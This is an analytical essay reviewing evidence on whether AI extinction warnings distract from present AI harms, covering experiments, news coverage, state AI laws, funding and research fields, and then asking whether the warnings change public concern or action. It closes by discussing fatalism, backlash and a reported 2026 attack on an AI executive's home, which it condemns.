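Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention and resources away from the harms AI causes now. This claim, the distraction thesis, could be true of individuals, news coverage or institutions, and evidence about one doesn't settle whether it is true of the others. A reader may worry about biased hiring software just as much after reading about extinction. But an editor may have room for only one of those stories, and a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose its subject.

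### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The best evidence on whether extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

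Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

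The distraction thesis predicts that the same headlines would lower people's ratings of present harms. Mostly they didn't:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
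| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 predictions in advance. Without an adjustment, three or four predictions would, on average, pass the test by luck even if all 69 were false.

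Only one of the seven results is clearly statistically significant, and it shows more concern about present harms. The −0.42 in the second experiment should interest critics. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, as one would expect if harms such as biased algorithms seem minor compared with extinction. This result narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance. The third experiment was larger and didn't find the effect again, so chance is the most likely explanation. But the third experiment also had no British participants and asked people to rate more statements, which might have made a difference.

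These experiments can't show what years of headlines do to people, because participants read for only a few minutes and answered straight away. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, so any distraction might have happened before the experiments began. Participants could also rate every danger highly, so the ratings don't show how people divide limited attention between dangers.

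The control group is another problem, because its members read nothing. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction might replace one about a wrongful arrest, and readers would miss whatever concern the second story would have raised. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, claiming only that talk of distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

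AI researchers probably hear more about extinction than almost anyone, yet most of them still worry about other things. Karanam reports that 3% of researchers in the University College London survey raised existential risk. More worried about controlling future systems, but the researchers were far more engaged with AI's effects on society in the near and medium term.

### How much of the news is about extinction

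Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, a period that includes the pause letter and, at its very end, the one-sentence extinction statement. The share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it. Total coverage grew much faster, from 132 articles a month to 842, so the number that mentioned danger rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380.

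Two of the researchers also read a sample of 400 sentences containing such language. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and about two thirds of those from after. Specific abuses such as fraud explain much of the increase. Vague threats also became about twice as common, and some of these may have alluded to extinction. But the share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9% (15 articles before ChatGPT and 100 after).

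Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured coverage of extinction more directly. They collected 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, dated between January 2022 and October 2024, and found that 16,312 described harm from AI. Of these, 50.6% mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal problems and violations of rights. Existential risks, which included loss of control, appeared in 7.24%, compared with 13% for discrimination and bias alone. Existential risks appeared in fewer than 3% of all the articles collected.

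The share varied less than one might expect. It was 9.1% in right-wing outlets and 6.8% in left-wing ones. By region, it reached 9% in Europe and the Middle East and was lowest in Africa.

These figures are rough. A language model sorted the articles, and in a test against human judgement it put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links also blocked access to nearly three quarters of the articles the researchers had hoped to read. Mistakes on this scale could move the 7% figure up or down by a few points, but they could hardly have made it this low if extinction had been the main story about AI.

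Extinction stories could still matter, even as a small average share of AI coverage, if they appeared at important moments. Neither study measured which stories led the front page, and an average over almost three years doesn't show what happened in a single week, such as the one after the extinction statement. Critics can reasonably argue that coverage in one week when ministers are deciding what to do matters more than a year of articles on the technology pages. But AI coverage grew so much that readers in 2023 could find many more stories about present harms than a year earlier.

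### What legislators have passed

Laws are a better test of what officials decided to do. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) analysed 276 AI laws that American states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 82 dealt with deepfakes, 24 with high-risk automated decisions and discrimination, and 10 with chatbots. Hayden counts laws about catastrophic risk among 19 transparency laws, a group that also includes rules on labelling AI-generated content and telling customers when they are dealing with a machine. By the end of 2025, only California and New York had passed safety laws for the most advanced models.

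Failed bills also take up legislators' time, and they show a similar pattern. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), high-risk automated decisions account for 11.7% of that year's state AI bills and employment for 9.6%, while the categories for AI safety and frontier models together account for 8.3%. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new AI laws that year, 67 of them restricting deepfakes. Trackers define AI laws differently, so their totals don't match, but all of them find far more activity on present harms.

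In 2026 state legislators turned to protecting children from AI. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, including fourteen on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, explain that the chatbot laws aim particularly to protect minors. States also tightened employment law, moving from rules that make employers disclose their use of AI to rules on audits and discrimination, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026). Brennen found that only Illinois was close to enacting a full safety law for frontier models, which it had done by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

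Critics have one good piece of evidence in the failure of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, since biased decisions about jobs and loans are among the harms they expected people to forget. Legislators introduced dozens of these bills in 2025, and all of them failed, according to the NYU Center on Technology Policy's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025). Colorado passed the best-known such law in 2024 but cut it back heavily in 2026.

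But the Trump administration is a more likely reason than extinction talk for legislators' reduced attention to bias. It attacked Colorado's law as "woke", and the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted those on child safety and data centres. Brennen found that states then turned towards those subjects. Legislators passed laws about chatbots, deepfakes and electricity bills, rather than the safety laws for frontier models that would be expected if fear of extinction had drawn attention from bias. Discrimination therefore seems to have lost attention mainly to other present harms.

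Governments have also addressed present harms. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, one of the few AI laws that Congress has passed, makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing, along with extra duties for developers of the most powerful models.

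Counting laws gives a short ban on fake campaign videos as much weight as California's SB 53. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a more careful method, in which researchers scored over 1,000 laws and other documents by how fully they cover 24 kinds of risk. Even that would miss the time spent on bills that fail, such as SB 1047, which occupied legislators, lobbyists and reporters for months and which Governor Newsom vetoed.

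### Money and researchers

The evidence on funding supports the critics more. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, which is on the safety side, listed $324.3 million in grants for 2025. That October, ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a programme on AI's effects on jobs, democracy and other parts of life. They planned to spend $500 million over five years, or an average of $100 million a year, which is about a third of what Coefficient Giving's fund listed for 2025.

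A gap in funding doesn't prove displacement, though. If nobody had persuaded Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn to worry about AI, they might have given their money to work on pandemics or malaria rather than to research on biased software. The foundations that already supported AI ethics also kept giving. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That was about four times as much per year as Ford's 2021 grant to the group.

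Displacement is more plausible in public spending, because a government pays for work on extinction risk and on present harms from one budget. Britain gave its AI safety taskforce £100 million in initial funding. In February 2024 it gave existing regulators, who handle matters such as privacy and discrimination, £10 million to prepare for AI. Officials chose that split after months of warnings about extinction, and it is the sort of decision that critics have in mind, though it doesn't prove that the regulators would otherwise have received more.

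AI safety and AI ethics might also draw researchers from each other. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller used lists of keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so the two could lose nearly all contact if a few people changed jobs.

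The near-equal numbers are weak evidence that safety research hasn't driven ethics research out of the conferences, because Roytburg and Miller deliberately included conferences devoted to ethics and left out the preprints and forum posts where a lot of safety research appears. A paper can also count as safety research because it makes image recognition more reliable, which has little to do with extinction.

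The separation doesn't show that one field took anything from the other. If different people do the two kinds of work, ethics researchers haven't switched from studying bias to studying extinction, although new students may have chosen safety because it had more money. The camps are also less separate than one might think from the 83.1% figure. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, just over half had published work that matched both sets of keywords.

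### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics usually state the distraction thesis in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn it into a formal argument so that they can test each part. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
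- It lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract people from present harms.

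Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the extinction warning, and that more money could pay for work on present harms too. They say there is no evidence that the warning increased investment. That is too strong, since fear of AI helped Anthropic raise its early money, though this doesn't show that fear caused the rise to $25.2 billion.

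On executives, they answer that rich industries have always influenced policy. Tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. This is a good point about where the influence comes from, but a warning could still give executives a new reason to take part in policy discussions.

They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. But a company has to respond when its product embarrasses it, so this case doesn't show what Google's executives would rather talk about, and it is very weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

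As evidence about politicians, they cite Biden's order and Newsom, who signed several deepfake bills in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047. One governor isn't much evidence either, and the later counts of state laws support their answer far better than their examples do.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. Some work helps with both present harms and existential risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated lies destroyed people's trust in health officials, a deadly pandemic would be harder to stop. Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction talk could cause some distraction, since a developer worried about bias might spend a month cleaning training data, while one worried about extinction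 might think this useless. But they conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported".

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has published several of the best-known extinction warnings. The paper lists this affiliation under his name, and it doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence carefully. Much of that evidence comes from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and felt closer to the safety camp than to its critics.

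Grunewald found that Google searches for AI ethics and its leading advocates had mostly held steady or grown since extinction became news. In a statistical model of the searches, a large rise in searches about extinction went with a moderate fall in searches about copyright and a moderate rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model's estimates relied on the assumption that nothing unmeasured was driving both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted wasn't true. The data stopped in late 2023, too early to show a slow change in what foundations fund or students choose to study.

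Swoboda and colleagues also show only that one version of the argument is weak, since extinction talk could distract people without having any of the four effects. For example, a foundation might have just one person who reads applications about AI, and she might spend her week on the ones about extinction.

### Whether the distraction happens among elites

Many critics object to the effect of extinction talk on agenda-setting, the process by which a fairly small group of ministers, advisers, funders and editors decides which problems get attention, not to its effect on ordinary readers' concern about bias. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiment with 10,800 members of the public can't test that complaint, because hardly any of the participants make those decisions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, treat the effect on institutions'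 agendas, funding and regulation as an open question even after Hoes and Gilardi's results.

Warnings of extinction clearly did reach policymakers. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that defends taking the risk seriously, points out that the subject had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the European Parliament. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that countries could deal with bias through their own laws and existing international talks. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it helps people already harmed by AI only if those talks produce results.

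*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The paper also argues that the focus on existential risk comes from wealthy people in rich countries, and that a focus on immediate harms doesn't properly describe what AI could do to people in poorer countries either.

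Officials' interest in extinction and in bias seems to have fallen together in 2025, when governments turned to investment and growth. If talk of extinction had been drawing attention away from bias, attention to bias should have recovered that year, but it didn't. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, the broad discrimination bills failed the same year. This evidence is not conclusive, because Donald Trump's return to office changed a great deal else at the same time.

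A better test would use records that governments already keep. Researchers could compare ministers' diaries, committee agendas and regulators' budgets before and after May 2023, and do the same for countries where extinction never became a political subject. If governments held fewer meetings about discrimination only where they held more about extinction, the critics would have evidence of displacement.

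## Whether the warning persuades people and moves them to act

People can believe that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it. An extinction warning might change what people believe, how worried they are, how highly they rank AI among the problems they care about (which political scientists call salience), or what they do. In 2026, polls found that many Americans believed in the danger and worried about it, but there was much less evidence that they made it a political priority or acted on it.

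### The same public, asked different questions

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents expected extinction and did not name AI as a top issue.

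That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected it. Rounding makes the one-in-13 share imprecise, but it is hardly higher than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI highly. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made people little more likely to treat it as a leading political issue. Some of them may have been thinking of a distant century, and people can tell a pollster they expect extinction without firmly believing it.

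Worry is also hard to measure. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (April 2023) found that 46% of 20,810 American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. But people can read that question in two ways. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could say she is not at all concerned, because it is so unlikely, or very concerned, because it would be terrible if it happened.

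Three months later, 70% of voters in another YouGov poll agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Many Americans apparently thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without being concerned about it themselves. People also find it easier to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence than to say they are afraid.

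Campaigners' own polls need particularly careful reading. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to do significant harm if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". A person could agree with that and still expect companies to add the safeguards, so the result doesn't measure how many people think such harm is likely.

Extinction also appears to worry fewer people than other risks do. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general in early 2026, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy.

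### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings would get people to act. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed these to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time seeing four randomly chosen messages and picking the most and least compelling while thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

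Messages about jobs did best. Those about children came next and were the most consistent, since all three of them did well. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, a claim Transformer later repeated. In the detailed results, however, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

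The test shows which messages people prefer, not how well each one works. If five leaflets each persuaded 10% of their readers to sign a petition and a sixth persuaded 9%, the sixth would rank last but still be worth printing. Every group of respondents saw messages, so the results had no baseline, and nobody had to sign anything.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. A badly written line about extinction could have lowered that theme's result in the same way.

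Even the winning theme might be less effective than expected in a real campaign. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They believe that the extinction risk is real and write that early warnings of it moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction theme fail. But they are promoting a strategy of building support around jobs and children, then using it to win safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might respond with something much smaller, such as age limits for chatbots.

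The foundation had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Asked about AI directly, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues say that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. That concern was therefore about as common as concern about jobs, and the difference appeared only when people had to choose which message would make them act.

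### Three explanations for the weak result

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail for three psychological reasons. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which few people would guess, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself can sound like fiction. Finally, people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and a parent can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

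All three explanations are inferences from research on other subjects, as the paper acknowledges. The message test didn't measure anyone's fear of death or grasp of exponential growth, so it can't show whether any of them is right.

The explanation about death fits the evidence worst. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped when newspapers reported that people had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and in August 2025 searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern death, did better than messages about extinction. The paper praises *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for changing public opinion, and attributes its success to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War. That supports the explanation about personal connection, but it also means that a message about mass death can work.

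A simpler explanation is that many respondents thought extinction was unlikely, or doubted that a petition could prevent it. The researchers could have checked this by asking them.

### A talk at Harvard and four articles for experts

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, spent another 35 discussing objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Audience members estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in surveys before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

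*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. These figures exaggerate the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% range and the next one up. The mean rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

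The event affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are small, though, and the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when people who had just changed their minds might have decided that they hadn't known much before.

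People who spend an evening at a talk with this title aren't typical of the public, as their starting estimates show. They may be unusually open to the argument, or their estimates may have started so high that the study understates the argument's effect on others. The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an expert argue for a high number and were answering the same question again an hour later. Soares and Kestin, who ran the study, accept that social pressure may have influenced the answers, though the survey was anonymous.

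A better study would offer tickets by lottery and survey the winners and losers a month later. It could also ask whether they had done anything, such as writing to a politician. At Harvard, the share who agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but agreeing with that statement takes little effort.

In the survey that found many AI experts unfamiliar with safety research, Field randomly assigned each expert to read one of four texts. Three were a text by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, and a vivid account of AI's near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse, didn't mention extinction and served as the comparison.

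The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had about the same effect as the WIRED article. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that a frightening story can put off the readers who know most about the technology.

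Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Experts also tend to have firmer opinions than people who have barely considered the subject. The much larger experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which tested concern about present harms, found that a few headlines made members of the public more worried about extinction, at least for a few minutes. The warning can probably persuade people who are new to it, but none of these studies shows that the effect lasts or that anyone acts on the warning.

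### What changed in 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk, which was a fair reading of the polls at the time. Concern had fallen from 46% to 43% when YouGov repeated its question in November 2023. A year later it was 36%, in a survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

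The figures were much higher in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to the 63% in the headlines. The pollster was Public First, a London firm, not the American election network of the same name. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival.

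| Date | What pollsters asked about | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI ending the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | AI ending the human race | 43% |
| Late 2024 | AI ending the human race | 36% |
| Early 2026 | "A technology" ending the human race | 41% |
| September 2026 | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 73% |

Opinion may have moved by less than 32 points in 2026. More people will be concerned about a system that could "potentially threaten" survival than about one that ends the human race, because the first is a much weaker claim. Politico's term "moderate" risk is also vague, and might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

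YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides better evidence of a real increase. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. The 2025 claim that concern wasn't growing is therefore out of date. The claim that few people treat AI as a political priority has held up better, but The Argument's 6% figure predates the Hugging Face hack and the September warnings and may have risen since.

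The results of the message test may also be out of date. Someone who has read about the Hugging Face hack has a real event to think of when a campaigner mentions loss of control. The same 18 messages are worth testing again.

People's demands depend on the choices pollsters give them. When Politico offered a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they delayed progress.

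Many people are also more worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, which is the danger the best-known campaigners warn about. Asked to choose, 52% told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own. Although 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, Politico found that about half of Americans thought those leaders believed their own extinction warnings, while only 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

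### Messages, events or better AI

It is hard to say what made people more worried. News of the hack, the letter from company staff, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown all came within two months, while the models kept improving.

Some of the change in attitudes came before the summer's warnings, so they can't explain all of it. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans were using AI more and liking it less. In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, particularly among young adults. People can also worry about jobs and privacy without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

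Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. The answers barely changed, and in September 53% expected more harm. Either the hack and the warnings had little effect, or they made people more afraid of the future without changing their view of the present. The second seems more likely, because YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the September warnings and also reported quickly rising concern in America.

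My best guess is that events and AI's progress mattered more than any particular message. Campaigners had been saying much the same thing since 2023, and concern was flat or falling for at least the first year and a half. By September 2026 people had seen AI do far more, and some of those issuing the warning worked at the companies building it. But without years of warnings about loss of control, many readers might have taken a hack for an ordinary security failure.

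Personal experience with AI may matter too. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may show people how capable it is, but people who follow technology closely are more likely to use AI and to have heard the warning. Pollsters could separate these explanations by interviewing the same people repeatedly and recording what they had read and used in between.

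### Whether the parties have divided

Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity in 2023, but by 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points. An Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans had opened before September. Early in 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov that they were concerned about a technology ending humanity. Trump's "hoax" posts came later, but his administration had criticised "doomers" since 2025. That may have contributed to the gap, because voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Democrats may also have become more worried because they distrust Trump and the technology executives close to him.

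Forlini suggests that the September attacks backfired, because hostility to AI "seems to have *grown*" since they began, and cites the 63% figure from Politico's poll. A single poll can't show growth, and this one was taken too early to support the claim. Its interviews ran from 13 to 15 September, starting on the day Trump first responded to the calls for a slowdown and ending before most people could have seen the administration's memes.

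The attacks hadn't convinced most of Trump's voters by then. In the Politico poll, 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters, and 44% of Trump's voters wanted a pause. That summer the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties differ in how worried they are, but they aren't divided as they are on abortion or gun control, where most of one party opposes most of the other.

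The results also depend on what researchers count as concern. Clearer Thinking combined worries about many AI problems into one score and found that political alignment had no significant effect on it. A Republican who worries more about censorship and a Democrat who worries more about discrimination could get the same score.

### Fatalism, backlash and violence

Fear doesn't help a campaign much if people think they can do nothing. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task was no longer to persuade people that superintelligence is bad. "It's about persuading people that they can make a difference," he said.

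Research on other frightening messages supports him. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed 127 papers, many of them on health, and found that fear generally changes attitudes and behaviour. It works better when the message also tells people they can do something effective. A voter can't stop an AI company by herself the way a smoker can stop smoking, so campaigners have to convince her that a petition or a vote is worth the trouble. Advocates who say everyone will die under current conditions may find this harder than those who give a probability, which adds a practical side to their dispute over tone.

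Nobody has measured how many people have given up hope because of the warning. Low turnout at protests is consistent with fatalism. In March 2026 a march called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to the offices of AI companies in San Francisco. Many of the millions of Americans who expected extinction may have stayed away because they felt powerless, but they may also have been busy, unaware of the march or less convinced than they had told a pollster.

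Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries more about backlash. He told Transformer that AI safety's main strengths are expert credibility and vague public support for regulation, and he fears that a clumsy popular movement could ruin both. The administration's campaign against effective altruism is the sort of reaction he might have predicted. But so far the backlash is among officials, since conservative voters are about as worried about extinction as they were in 2023.

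The most serious harm is violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk earlier that year, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public Discord forum. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected with him, over shots fired at the house.

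PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Posting in a public forum doesn't make someone a member of the group, and the posts alone don't show that anyone there encouraged him. Still, if he did it, his writing suggests that fear of extinction was part of the reason. Someone who is sure that a company will kill eight billion people may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. An attack makes no sense even by that reasoning, because burning down one executive's house would not stop OpenAI or its competitors, and it would make peaceful campaigners easier to dismiss.

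We can't infer from one attack how often the warning leads to violence. Transformer points out that climate activists have described a threat to humanity for decades, with fewer attacks than one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It also suggests that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. But a single person can kill someone, and campaigners can't choose who hears them.

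Some Reddit and Instagram users applauded the attack, while people who work on AI safety quickly condemned it. The applause seems to have come more from hatred of billionaires than from fear of extinction, and a handful of comments can't show how many people felt that way.

Campaigners can at least control their own language. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the wording. He still considers extinction the main danger, but now thinks campaigners should take "side roads" to it, starting with people worried about their children or a data centre next door.
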